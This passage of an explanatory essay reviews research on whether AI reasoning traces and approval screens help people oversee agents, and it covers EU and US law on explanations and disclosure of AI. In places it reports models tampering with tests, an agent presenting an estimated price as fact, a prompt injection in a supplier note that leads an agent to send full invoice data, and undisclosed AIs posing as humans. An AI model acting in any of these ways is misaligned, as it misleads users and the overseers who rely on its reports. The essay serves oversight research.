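| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 66.0% | 43.9% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 57.3% | 40.9% | 60.4% |

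False trust here means the share of accepted answers that were wrong. (Some of the published accuracy figures differ by about a point from what the acceptance rates imply.)

In a study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw only the answer had the highest false trust, at 47.3%. People who also read the reasoning trace accepted far more right answers than that group and no more wrong ones, and they tied for the best accuracy. If these figures are taken at face value, the traces improved people's judgment. The figures contradict the paper's conclusion that traces and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative" and increase false trust compared with showing the answer alone.

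People who read arguments for and against accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than the answer-only group. So did readers of summaries, although the paper describes arguments for and against as the only condition with this result. The one-sided argument comes closest to pure persuasion because its readers accepted the most wrong answers, but their acceptance of right answers rose by much more than their acceptance of wrong ones.

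In a footnote, Palod and colleagues attribute the high false trust in the answer-only group to the participants' limited knowledge. But they chose participants with limited knowledge for all five groups. If the answer-only group did worst because they had nothing else to judge the answers by, the explanations must have given the other groups something useful.

The sample is too small to rank the five conditions. Each group judged about 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones. Even if all these judgments were independent, the difference between two groups in the share of wrong answers they accepted would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. But each person made eight judgments, so the true margin is probably wider. The seven-point advantage of two-sided arguments over traces could therefore be chance, as could every difference in accuracy between the groups. The 15-point rise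 in hits among trace readers is borderline, and with this many comparisons one borderline result is to be expected.

The study found no sign that traces make people accept more wrong answers, and its results make a very large effect of that kind unlikely in this setting. The results also suggest that none of the explanations helped much, since the best groups were right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

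People were also poor judges of which explanations had helped them. In 83% of cases, they said the one-sided argument helped them understand how the model had reached its answer, although the argument's author had no access to the model's reasoning. They said the same of the actual trace in 56.5% of cases. Readers accepted 87% of answers when they found the trace helpful and 36% when they found it unhelpful, but their judgments were correct more often when they found it unhelpful (67%, compared with 56%). An unconvincing trace may therefore have been more useful, because it gave readers a reason to doubt the answer.

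### Flaws that readers miss

People can only use an explanation to catch a mistake if they notice what is wrong with the explanation. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) planted flaws in some explanations, left others sound, and counted how many readers found the flaws. Each of 800 online workers saw one picture with a short description of a social situation, followed by a model's reasoning and verdict on whether the behavior was morally acceptable. The planted flaws were a missing step, a contradiction or an invented detail.

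Participants reported an error in the reasoning for 69% of the explanations with a contradiction and 66% of those with an invented detail, but only 39% of those with a missing step. They also reported an error in 15.5% of the sound explanations, so some of the 39% were probably lucky guesses. Park and colleagues had asked every participant directly whether there was an error. Ana's agent won't ask her that, so she would probably miss more errors.

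People who overlooked a flaw in an explanation rated their trust in the system at 3.1 on a seven-point scale, close to the 3.2 from people who read a sound explanation. People who noticed the flaw rated their trust at 2.0. Noticing the flaw may have lowered their trust, but people who already distrusted the system may also have looked harder for flaws.

Missing steps matter most because models omit steps so often. When Park and colleagues examined the reasoning of six models on the same kind of task, the flaw in 56% to 68% of the explanations was a missing step. AI readers also tend to overlook these omissions. In repeated trials, a model asked to find errors caught every contradiction but only 28% of the omissions. In another test, telling the model specifically to look for missing premises raised detection to 90%, but it also wrongly flagged half of the sound explanations. Companies rely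 on AI models to monitor agents' traces, so this problem affects them as well as Ana.

The researchers also varied the tone of the reasoning. When it used words such as "definitely" and "clearly", 40.5% of readers reported an error, compared with 47.0% for the original wording and 50.4% for hedged wording. Agreement with the verdict and trust in the system hardly changed. Park and colleagues conclude that a confident tone makes readers scrutinize the reasoning less. However, these averages appear to include explanations with no errors, so part of the drop may be fewer false alarms. The researchers did find the effect strongest for missing steps, where it does the most harm.

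People reviewing an agent's work can also miss its mistakes. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent, with twelve people in each. Its users can edit the plan, take over the browser and approve actions that can't be undone. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the price for a child, so it estimated one. Only three of the participants noticed, and none of them worked out the correct answer.

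In another task, a participant read in the log that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart and believed it, although the cart contained only two.

Participants in the second study who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. People can easily make this mistake when they see a list of steps, because an agent can open the right page on the right website and still copy the wrong number. Kambhampati and colleagues warn against treating a trace as proof, and their warning applies here even when the record of the steps is accurate.

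### How people approve actions in practice

People who use agents every day often approve actions less carefully than study participants, who know that someone is interested in their decisions. Many products also make it hard to be careful.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares how several agents ask users for approval. Devin, a coding agent, asks for approval of the whole plan instead of each step. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, by default shows the raw command it wants to run, which a programmer may be able to judge but most other people can't. ChatGPT Actions and Manus, a general-purpose agent, by default ask for permission without giving any context. Prompts give the most information when they accompany plans and file changes, but prompts for single commands are much more common and usually consist of one line.

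A short command can also hide what it does. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports of agents mishandling files, gives the example of a prompt to run "python3 setup.py". The prompt looks routine, but a user who approves it allows the agent to run anything the script contains.

Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 incidents. Users had switched on automatic approval in 80 of these, and the prompt was uninformative in 31, so at least six involved both. Users knew that automatic approval was risky but preferred it to answering hundreds of prompts in a session. These incidents show why an approval prompt is weak evidence that a person reviewed anything, but not how often automatic approval leads to trouble, because they include only cases in which something went wrong.

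Users who turn off approval prompts may still be paying attention. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced users of Claude Code approve actions automatically more often than newcomers but also interrupt the agent more often. They seem to supervise the agent's work generally instead of approving each step. It is unknown whether they catch more mistakes this way, because an interruption may come too late or be unnecessary.

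Professional software developers take shortcuts too. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed seventeen experienced developers and found that some treated passing tests as a guarantee that an agent's code was correct. This is reasonable when the tests are good and the agent hasn't tampered with them, but some models in OpenAI's monitoring experiments did tamper with tests. Tests of the code also don't show what else the agent did while writing it, such as deleting a file elsewhere.

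Close supervision also has a drawback. An interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said that following an agent too closely turns a user into "more of a maintainer of AI". Ana would probably feel the same way if she had to read forty prompts to recover €120.

Users who want fewer prompts can often let an automated reviewer decide, but they may not be able to see how it does so. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) considers a third option, in which users write rules that settle some requests in advance. Ana might allow any email to the hotel but require her approval for any settlement below €120. Such rules save effort only if she foresees the situations that matter, and a rule that was sensible when she wrote it may not fit what the agent encounters later.

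Keeping bad actions away from users may also be easier than making users better at fixing them. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) reports a comparison of ways to oversee agents that operate a computer, in which the choice of method had more effect on how often users encountered problematic actions than on their ability to correct them.

### Which designs helped, and when

In Palod and colleagues' experiment, false trust was lowest when participants saw arguments for and against an answer, though the difference could be due to chance. Two-sided arguments could plausibly help because a reader who sees only supporting arguments has to think of the objections alone. They seemed most useful to participants who thought they could solve the problem with more time. This group judged 64% of answers correctly with two-sided arguments and 47% with the answer alone. Participants who said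 they already knew the answer did better without the arguments. These subgroups are very small, and nobody appears to have tested two-sided arguments on an agent's actions.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a related design that paired a checklist of the task's requirements with a list of the agent's assumptions. For example, when estimating the price of museum memberships, the agent had assumed that nobody wanted to bring guests. Participants recognized 65% of wrong answers with this design and 39% with a flowchart of the agent's steps, but the designs came with different tasks, so some of the gap may be due to difficulty. The researchers then built a full interface around the checklist. In the third study, people found errors faster with this interface, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right.

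Sources that people can check have done more than explanations to keep them from relying on wrong answers. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources made them rely less on wrong ones. With a source, readers can check the answer against something the model didn't write.

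Martin-Boyle and colleagues asked 26 researchers to edit AI-written answers about scientific papers, both with ordinary citations and with an interface that splits an answer into separate claims, links each to evidence in the papers and marks those without support. The researchers trusted the AI less with the detailed interface but changed about as much of its text. Martin-Boyle and colleagues attribute the lack of extra editing to limited time and the effort of checking. The amount of editing is an imperfect measure of overreliance, since some of the text left alone may have been correct. Still, people who distrust an answer need time to check it, and they may not have that time when they use a product meant to speed up their work.

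The best results come from giving people the relevant facts at the moment they approve an action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile some invoices and send an auditor only the totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note cause the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks the user for permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so an approval prompt that describes only this last step gives the user no reason to refuse.

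Hossain and colleagues assigned 80 volunteers to four versions of the approval screen. Each person decided whether to approve twelve requests, half of which would have broken the user's instructions.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action, including file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
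| Also the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of their combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Approvals of unsafe requests fell much more than approvals of legitimate ones, so people didn't just become more reluctant to approve anything. Most of the improvement came from adding facts. Stating the combined effect as well led to an estimated further reduction in unsafe approvals of about 8 percentage points after statistical adjustment, but the data are compatible with anything from a 20-point reduction to a 4-point increase. Stating the combined effect made no difference for violations that depended on a chain of several earlier steps.

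These screens relied on the user's own words and a record of the agent's actions that the agent couldn't edit, and didn't show the agent's reasoning. For Ana, the equivalent would be a prompt that quotes her request for €120 directly above an email that accepts €60. She could see the problem without reading the trace or knowing whether it was faithful.

The study's conditions were favorable, however. Half of the requests were unsafe, so participants had good reason to stay alert, and each session lasted only about 20 minutes. Someone who has approved three hundred harmless requests in a row may stop reading the screen, however good it is. Participants also saw correct statements about what each action would do. When Hossain and colleagues tested the software that has to produce such statements, it detected 107 of 120 violations, reported missing evidence for six, and let seven pass without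 warning.

The same software can also block actions by itself. In simulated attacks on two agents, it reduced unauthorized actions from 52 to 6 and from 58 to 7 in 120 runs each, and each agent completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate tasks. Hossain and colleagues suggest letting software stop clear violations and asking a person only when evidence is missing, with the screen stating what is missing. People would then see fewer prompts and probably tire less, but the researchers haven't yet tested whether people decide these harder cases well.

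## What the law requires about an agent's reasoning

Neither the EU's AI Act nor its data protection law explicitly requires anyone to show an agent's plan or reasoning trace. But several provisions come close, and a company might try to satisfy them with a trace. The strongest is a right to an explanation of automated decisions, and the EU's highest court has ruled that a detailed description of every step doesn't satisfy it.

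Suppose Ana applies for a loan from her bank, which uses an AI agent to handle applications. The agent looks up her account, requests her credit file, works out what she can afford and sends her a refusal. This time the bank is the agent's deployer, and Ana is the outsider who receives the message.

| Provision | Who owes it to whom | Would a raw trace satisfy it? | When it applies to a loan agent |
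|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12 (record-keeping) | The provider builds in logging, which serves the provider, the deployer and the authorities | No, it requires a record of events | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 13 (information) | The provider to the deployer | No, it requires instructions for the whole system | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 14 (human oversight) | The provider, for the people who oversee the system | Not by itself | 2 December 2027 |
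| AI Act, Article 86 (explanation) | The deployer to the affected person | No, it requires a clear explanation | 2 August 2026 on paper, perhaps later in practice |
| Data protection law, Article 15(1)(h) | Whoever controls the data processing to the affected person | No, the explanation must be concise and intelligible | Now |

### Logs, instructions and oversight

Articles 12, 13 and 14 cover only high-risk AI systems, which fall into two groups. The first is AI used for purposes listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring, education and, as the National Law Review notes, credit assessment. The second is AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. The agent that chased Ana's hotel refund is probably in neither group, but an agent that assesses her creditworthiness is in the first.

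Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks, follow the system after its sale and monitor its operation. Article 12 lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification systems: the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. All of these belong in an action record. For the loan agent, a log of the account lookup, the credit file request and the refusal would probably be enough.

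The word "events" in Article 12 is loose and should arguably cover an agent's reasoning too. After the Hugging Face break-in, investigators needed the agents' reasoning to work out why the agents acted as they did. A provider could record reasoning traces for that purpose, but Article 12 doesn't specifically require it. A trace alone would also be a poor log, because a model can write that it has checked a credit file when it hasn't.

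Article 12 doesn't give Ana a right to see the log. Other articles require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, and let authorities request the provider's logs.

Under Article 13, the bank, as deployer, must be able to interpret the system's output and use it appropriately. The provider therefore has to supply instructions that cover matters such as the system's accuracy, its limitations and how to read its logs. For example, the provider might warn that the agent often misjudges the income of self-employed people. To learn this from traces like the one of Ana's application, the bank would have to compare many of them with the applicants' real incomes.

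Article 14 comes closest to requiring that somebody see an agent's reasoning. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it, and they must stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much. A loan officer who sees only the word "refuse" can do little of this.

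But Article 14 requires a result without specifying how to achieve it. Given the experiments on users, a provider that offered raw traces as its means of oversight would have a weak case. The approval screens that worked best for Hossain and colleagues showed the user's instructions beside a log of what the agent had done, without any of its reasoning. For the loan officer, the equivalent screen would show the bank's lending rules beside the figures the agent used.

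All three articles were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III, and a year later for AI in regulated products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. Under the amended Article 113, they now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The main reasons the Omnibus gives are that the technical standards that would help companies comply were late, and so were the national bodies and procedures for checking compliance.

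The Commission may also limit the duties in Articles 9 to 15 for regulated products whose own safety law already protects people at least as well. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify where those limits will apply. Credit assessment isn't a product of this kind, so the loan agent's provider gets sixteen more months to comply but can't expect its duties to be reduced this way.

### The logic involved

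Ana doesn't have to wait for those dates, because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already covers automated decisions and the Omnibus does not change it. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The regulation's own example is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. A company may still make such decisions in some cases, such as when a contract requires it or the person has explicitly consented. In these two cases, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

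Article 15(1)(h) also entitles the person to obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved" from the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. The Court of Justice of the European Union clarified how much information the controller must provide in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, whom the Court calls CK, a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit assessment company, had automatically rated her as not creditworthy enough. When she asked how it had reached that rating, the company said it had given certain data about her equal weight, and supplied her with a score indicating very good credit. It claimed that anything further was a trade secret.

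An expert appointed by the Vienna court wanted CK to receive much more: the data behind each factor, the mathematical formula, her value for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The company would also have had to supply a list of scores calculated by the same rule over a year, so that CK could check all this.

The CJEU confirmed that people have a right to an explanation. The controller must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets that standard. The Court suggested that for a credit profile it might be enough to tell the person how much different data would have changed the result.

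The explanation must be accurate as well as brief, because it has to describe the procedure "actually applied". CK had received a simple account that didn't fit the decision, and the Court held that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain the procedure that produced the real result. A reasoning trace could fail both requirements, since it may be too long for the applicant to follow and may not accurately reflect what produced the refusal.

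A bank can't refuse Ana an explanation just because its supplier regards the agent's reasoning as proprietary. If a controller believes that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person receives. Austria had a law that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, but the Court ruled that EU law doesn't allow this.

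### Explaining the loan refusal

Suppose Ana earns €2,000 a month after tax and the new loan would cost her €300 a month. Her credit file shows a car loan that costs another €500 a month. Her repayments would total €800, or 40% of her income, which is above the bank's limit of 35%. An adequate explanation could state in three sentences that the bank compared her repayments with her income, that it counted the car loan, and that it would have approved her application without the car loan. If Ana had paid off the car in the spring, she would then know that her file is out of date and what to send the bank.

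The agent's trace might run to several pages. In it, the agent might try two ways of averaging Ana's salary, consider whether a transfer from her sister counts as income, and discuss the bank's fraud checks before it reaches the car loan. Ana could easily conclude that the transfer had counted against her and waste her appeal disputing it.

The bank still has to establish that the car loan was the reason, and the trace is only one piece of evidence. The bank can also rerun the application without the car loan, much as the intervention tests of monitorability change one thing in a prompt. It would need many runs, because language models don't always give the same answer to the same input. If the agent refused the application in 97 of 100 runs with the car loan and in 4 of 100 without it, the explanation would be well supported whatever the trace contained.

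If the agent refused Ana's unchanged application in only 60 of 100 runs, the bank could hardly name a principle that the agent had applied. The CJEU ruled that complexity doesn't excuse a controller from explaining, so the bank would do better to let ordinary software apply the 35% limit and use the agent only to collect the figures.

Ana may be able to get parts of the trace another way. The GDPR also entitles people to a copy of their personal data, and the Court held that this includes the credit profile a company has produced about them. If the bank has stored the trace, any guess in it about Ana's income is arguably her personal data too. She could then get the passages about herself, subject to other people's rights and trade secrets, but not necessarily the whole trace. The judgment in CK's case didn't concern reasoning traces, so whether she has this right is not settled.

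### When a person makes the decision

The GDPR may still cover the case even if the bank says that a loan officer made the decision and the agent only advised. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*. The bank's argument would probably fail if the officer approves whatever the agent recommends, but it might succeed if the officer really reconsiders each case.

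Article 86 of the AI Act matters most in this second situation. It covers decisions that a deployer bases on output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III, except critical infrastructure systems, and the decision doesn't have to be fully automated. If the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can obtain a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. Ana might be told that the agent calculated the 40% and the officer saw no reason for an exception.

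Article 86 applies only where no other EU law provides the same right. An opinion piece published by AlgoSoc before the Act was adopted therefore questioned how much Article 86 would add if the GDPR already contains a right to an explanation. Article 86 adds most where a person has genuinely made the decision with an AI system's help.

It isn't clear whether Ana can use it yet. The Omnibus postponed the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, but Article 86 is in a different chapter. The law firm Steptoe notes in *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* that duties the Omnibus doesn't address keep their dates, which for Article 86 means 2 August 2026. But the rule that classifies the uses in Annex III as high-risk is in one of the postponed sections. A bank could argue that no system is legally high-risk before December 2027, so Article 86 doesn't yet require it to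 explain anything. Ana could reply that credit assessment has been in the annex all along. The bank's argument seems somewhat stronger, because Article 86 refers to high-risk systems and not just to the uses in the annex.

Even if Ana is right, she may not know to ask. Article 26(11) will require deployers to tell people when a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them, but that duty has been postponed.

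### Reasoning and the marking of AI content

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), this content includes an email that an agent writes to a customer, but not the agent's "intermediate processing steps such as reasoning and chain of thought". Marking is meant to help people tell AI-generated material from other material, and most reasoning never reaches anyone who could be misled about its origin.

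The relevant paragraph doesn't distinguish between hidden reasoning and reasoning shown on a user's screen. A summary that Ana can read looks more like ordinary AI-generated text than an intermediate step, so a cautious provider might mark it. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the CJEU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The exclusion has little effect on planning transparency. A mark would show that a machine wrote the trace, which anyone reading it already knows, and wouldn't require a company to let anyone read it. The exclusion also doesn't release anyone from other duties. The European Commission states that complying with Article 50 doesn't replace obligations elsewhere in the Act or affect data protection duties.

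### What developers owe to evaluators and authorities

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, goes further, but signing it is voluntary. Its safety chapter covers the most capable models. Signatories commit, with some exceptions, to giving independent evaluators free access to these models' chains of thought where they exist. The code also mentions chain-of-thought transparency as an example of an emerging safety measure. Neither provision gives users or people like Ana any access.

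California's frontier AI law, SB 53 of 2025, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. A developer might well discover such deception by reading the model's reasoning traces, but the law doesn't require it to keep them readable or show them to anyone. New York's RAISE Act, which the state revised to resemble California's law, also relies on frameworks and incident reports. A developer wouldn't break either law just by releasing a model that is harder to monitor than its last one.

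### Why an explanation is not a trace

The CJEU derived the right to an explanation from a person's need to be able to dispute the decision. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations under Article 86 must let people challenge AI decisions effectively. Someone therefore has to select what mattered and explain it to a reader who knows nothing about the system. A safety evaluator needs the unedited reasoning, because a selective explanation may leave out the passage that reveals misconduct.

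Using the same text for both needs could make it worse for each. If banks had to send applicants the raw trace, they would want traces to be short, polite and legally harmless, which would create the kind of training pressure that Korbak and colleagues warned about. Ana would get a more readable document, but it might no longer show an investigator that the agent had, for example, guessed her income from her postcode.

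## The arguments for and against telling people they are dealing with an AI

Telling the hotel clerk that an AI wrote Ana's email takes one line, far less work than explaining how the agent reasoned. People disagree about whether anyone is obliged to tell him.

In *Turing's Red Flag* (2015), the computer scientist Toby Walsh proposed a law that would require AI systems to disclose what they are. The name refers to Alan Turing, who suggested in 1950 that a machine could show it thinks by passing for a human in written conversation, and to a British law of 1865 that required someone carrying a red flag to walk in front of every motor vehicle. Under Walsh's law, designers would have to build autonomous systems that people are unlikely to mistake for anything else, and each system would have to "identify itself at the start of any interaction with another agent". This would also apply between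 machines, so if an AI agent contacted a hotel that used an agent of its own, both would have to identify themselves.

Walsh admits that the 1865 red flag law restricted cars more than safety required, and that the railways profited from it. Parliament dropped it in 1896. He thinks society might also repeal a Turing red flag law one day, because a new technology is most dangerous while people are still getting used to it.

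Most of the reasons Walsh and later writers give for disclosure fall under four arguments: hiding the machine deceives people, people need to know in order to decide what to believe and confide, hidden machines can be used to fake public opinion, and some people don't want to deal with a machine. An objection that defeats one of these arguments may not defeat the others.

### Hiding the machine as deception

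Someone who hears a human voice or reads an email signed "Ana" will usually assume a person is behind it, and the operator knows this. If it is wrong to let people act on a false belief that you encouraged and could easily correct, the operator should tell them they are dealing with an AI.

The argument doesn't apply to people who have agreed to the pretence. Walsh accepts that a machine posing as a human could make interactive fiction more engaging, and a reader who has chosen such a story isn't being deceived.

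Google Duplex is a good test of this argument because its calls seemed otherwise harmless. At a conference in May 2018, Google played recordings of the assistant phoning a hair salon and a restaurant. It said "um" and "mm-hmm", and the people who answered gave no sign of realizing they were talking to software. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2020) cited these imitated speech habits when it discussed whether machines should have to identify themselves.

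A salon employee who takes a call from Google's Duplex gets a booking, and her only loss is that she wrongly believes she spoke to a person. Fillers such as "um" have an innocent use, covering pauses while the software works, but they also make the caller sound human. One sentence at the start of the call would have prevented the mistake, and after public criticism Google said that Duplex would identify itself. The case will seem trivial to people who think deception is wrong only when it causes harm, but it matters more to those who think even harmless deception is wrong.

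Telling people they are dealing with an AI prevents no deception if they already know. The EU's disclosure rule has an exception for obvious cases. Joan Barata Mir's *Transparency Obligations for All AI Systems* (2025), which appears on the website of a technology industry association, argues that the duty shouldn't apply where there is clearly no risk of deception. It adds that some output is recognizable as AI-generated, for instance because it is very fast and comprehensive. How often this justifies not telling people depends on how often they really can tell.

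### Can people tell?

People can tell they are dealing with an AI in a chat window headed "AI assistant", but elsewhere they are often unsure. *RealityTest* (2026), a study from Britain's AI Security Institute, surveyed 503 people in the UK, and 62.6% said they had at some point been uncertain whether they were dealing with a human or an AI, mostly in customer service.

Experiments based on Turing's game measure how often people mistake a machine for a person, rather than how unsure they are. A judge chats with a person and a machine, then picks the human. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* reports that judges in one such experiment picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. Guessing would have given 50%, so the judges found the model more convincing than the actual people. But the model had instructions to play a particular kind of person, and its success rate fell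 sharply without them. An operator who wants to hide a machine can write such instructions too.

*A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025) calls it premature to claim that machines have passed the Turing test. The San Diego judges had five minutes to split between two conversations. Temtsin and colleagues ran 37 games with no time limit, and only one judge mistook the machine for the human. But they used GPT-4-Turbo, which is much older than current models, so the judges may have succeeded because the model was weak. The paper also describes a follow-up to the San Diego experiment with fifteen-minute games, in which judges did no better than guessing, correctly identifying GPT-5 in 41% of games and Llama 3.1 in 44%.

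Judges in these games know that one of the two is a machine and are looking for it, unlike the hotel clerk. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025), a study of romance scams, came closer to the clerk's situation. The researchers told 22 participants that they would be messaging two people for a week, but one of the two was a language model set up to imitate human texting. Participants trusted the model more than the human and complied with its requests 46% of the time, compared with 18% for the human. The study is too small to measure these differences precisely, but it does not support the idea that people will recognize a machine in a longer conversation.

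An AI may be easier to recognize by voice. In *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset* (2026), people talked on calls to an AI that didn't identify itself as one. One participant who noticed within thirty seconds said the voice made it "really obvious", while others never realized. Asking participants when they had noticed also revealed that they had been talking to an AI, so some may have exaggerated how quickly they knew.

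People also mistake humans for AIs. *Are you an AI?* (2026) covers 1,157 crisis-line conversations in which clients suspected that their human counselor was an AI. They often became suspicious when replies were impersonal or repetitive, or didn't directly answer a question, which can easily happen when a human has several chats open.

On this evidence, a company can reasonably say it is obvious that people are dealing with an AI when they use a labelled chat window, but not when they receive an email signed with a guest's name.

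### What to believe and what to confide

The second argument is that knowing they are dealing with an AI helps people decide how far to trust it and what is safe to tell it. Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure By Design*, warn that people who don't know may reveal sensitive information, trust the AI's advice too much or fall for fraud. Walsh adds that they may credit it with human abilities it lacks, or become attached to it.

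Knowing that they are dealing with an AI can also give people reason to trust it more. In one of Walsh's examples, a driver at a changing traffic light can expect an approaching car to stop if she knows that it is autonomous.

But knowing that they are dealing with an AI can make people's decisions worse. Suppose a chatbot correctly warns a man that two of his medicines are dangerous together, and he ignores the warning out of prejudice because he was told it came from a chatbot. Experiments can measure how common this is, but the objection has some force even if such cases are rare.

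The usual reply is that a company shouldn't decide which of its customers' doubts are unreasonable, especially when it profits from the answer. A company that hides a good system from prejudiced customers could also hide a bad one from sensible customers. It could instead publish the system's error rate or have a pharmacist confirm the warning. This reply is convincing as a rule for companies, but it means some people will turn down help that they would have accepted if someone had fooled them. Whether that is acceptable depends on what disclosure is for. The man with the two medicines is a serious counterexample if disclosure is meant to produce better decisions, but not if it is meant to leave decisions with the people they affect, because his bad decision was his to make.

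Disclosure also can't inform people who don't notice it. Gausen and colleagues point out that labels lose their effect as people get used to them. The notices they found on Claude and Character.AI, a companion platform, were in small print. They suggest the small print may be deliberate, because it technically meets the requirement without disturbing users who want to stay immersed. A company might then use a notice that few people read as proof that its customers knew they were dealing with an AI.

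This is a good objection to small print, but other notices are harder to ignore. Walsh imagines a phone call in which the caller first hears that she is about to talk to an AI bot and can press 1 for a person. Having that choice gives her a reason to listen.

Some laws require regular reminders, which raises another problem. Someone who talks to a companion chatbot every evening because she has nobody else to talk to already knows it is an AI. She learns nothing from a reminder every few hours, and it may make her feel lonelier. Nobody is deceiving her, so the first argument gives no reason to remind her.

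Reminders can still be useful if people lose track of the fact that they are talking to an AI. *RealityTest* includes companionship and roleplay among the situations in which awareness may fade, although only 7 of its 356 reports were of this kind. People who have completely lost track wouldn't report being unsure, so the true number could be higher. Gausen and colleagues would let a chatbot stay in character until the user asks what it is. This spares lonely users unwanted reminders, but it doesn't help someone who has stopped wondering.

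### Counterfeit people

Undisclosed AIs can also mislead people who never talk to them. In a 2023 essay in The Atlantic, quoted in Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett called AIs that pass for humans "counterfeit people" and wanted to outlaw making them or passing them along. He argued that democracy depends on the informed consent of the governed, and that counterfeit people could manipulate voters or exhaust them until they stopped paying attention. He expected enormous damage to trust even if people learned to expose the fakes. The crisis-line clients who doubted real counselors are a small example of what he feared.

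The argument for disclosure applies to public opinion because people judge what others think partly by how many of them say it, and a machine can easily produce any number of apparently separate speakers. A reader therefore can't tell 500 citizens from one person with 500 accounts. Even if every comment from those accounts were true and polite, she would be wrong about how many people hold the view.

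Readers aren't good at spotting AI-generated comments. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), people compared human online discussions with AI-generated ones and picked the human discussion 61% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

Dennett backed the historian Yuval Noah Harari's call to make AI disclosure mandatory. In a passage reproduced in *the problem with counterfeit people* (2023), Dennett proposes a watermark modelled on the EURion constellation, a pattern on banknotes that many photocopiers detect and will not copy. Phones and computers would detect the watermark in AI output and warn the user, and anyone who disabled the watermark would face "horrific penalties".

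The comparison with banknotes is imperfect because the central banks that add the pattern want to prevent forgery. An AI watermark has to come from whoever generates the text, and people who want to deceive can use a model that doesn't add one. A disclosure law would therefore mostly affect honest operators, though it would also let the authorities prosecute dishonest ones they catch. *The Human-or-Machine Matter* (2023) raises the question of whether to label interactions with humans instead. That would be harder to evade if the labels were reliable, but people would have to prove they were human, which could mean giving up their anonymity.

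*Counterfeit digital persons* (Schliesser, 2023) calls Dennett's essay "alarmist". Some readers of Daily Nous thought the essay contradicted Dennett's own philosophy, in which a system has beliefs to the extent that treating it as having them helps to predict it. They asked what makes a chatbot counterfeit if it is useful to treat it as a person. Others replied that Dennett never equated having beliefs with being a person, so someone can think that an AI has beliefs and still want to stop companies from passing it off as human. The reply seems right, and disclosure doesn't require anyone to settle what goes on inside the machine.

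In April 2025 the moderators of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it, revealed that University of Zurich researchers had been posting AI-written comments there for months as part of an experiment, without telling users. In some of the more than 1,700 comments, the AI claimed to be a rape survivor or a trauma counselor. The researchers said that disclosure would have made the study impossible, and that one of them had checked every comment before posting it. They later decided not to publish the results.

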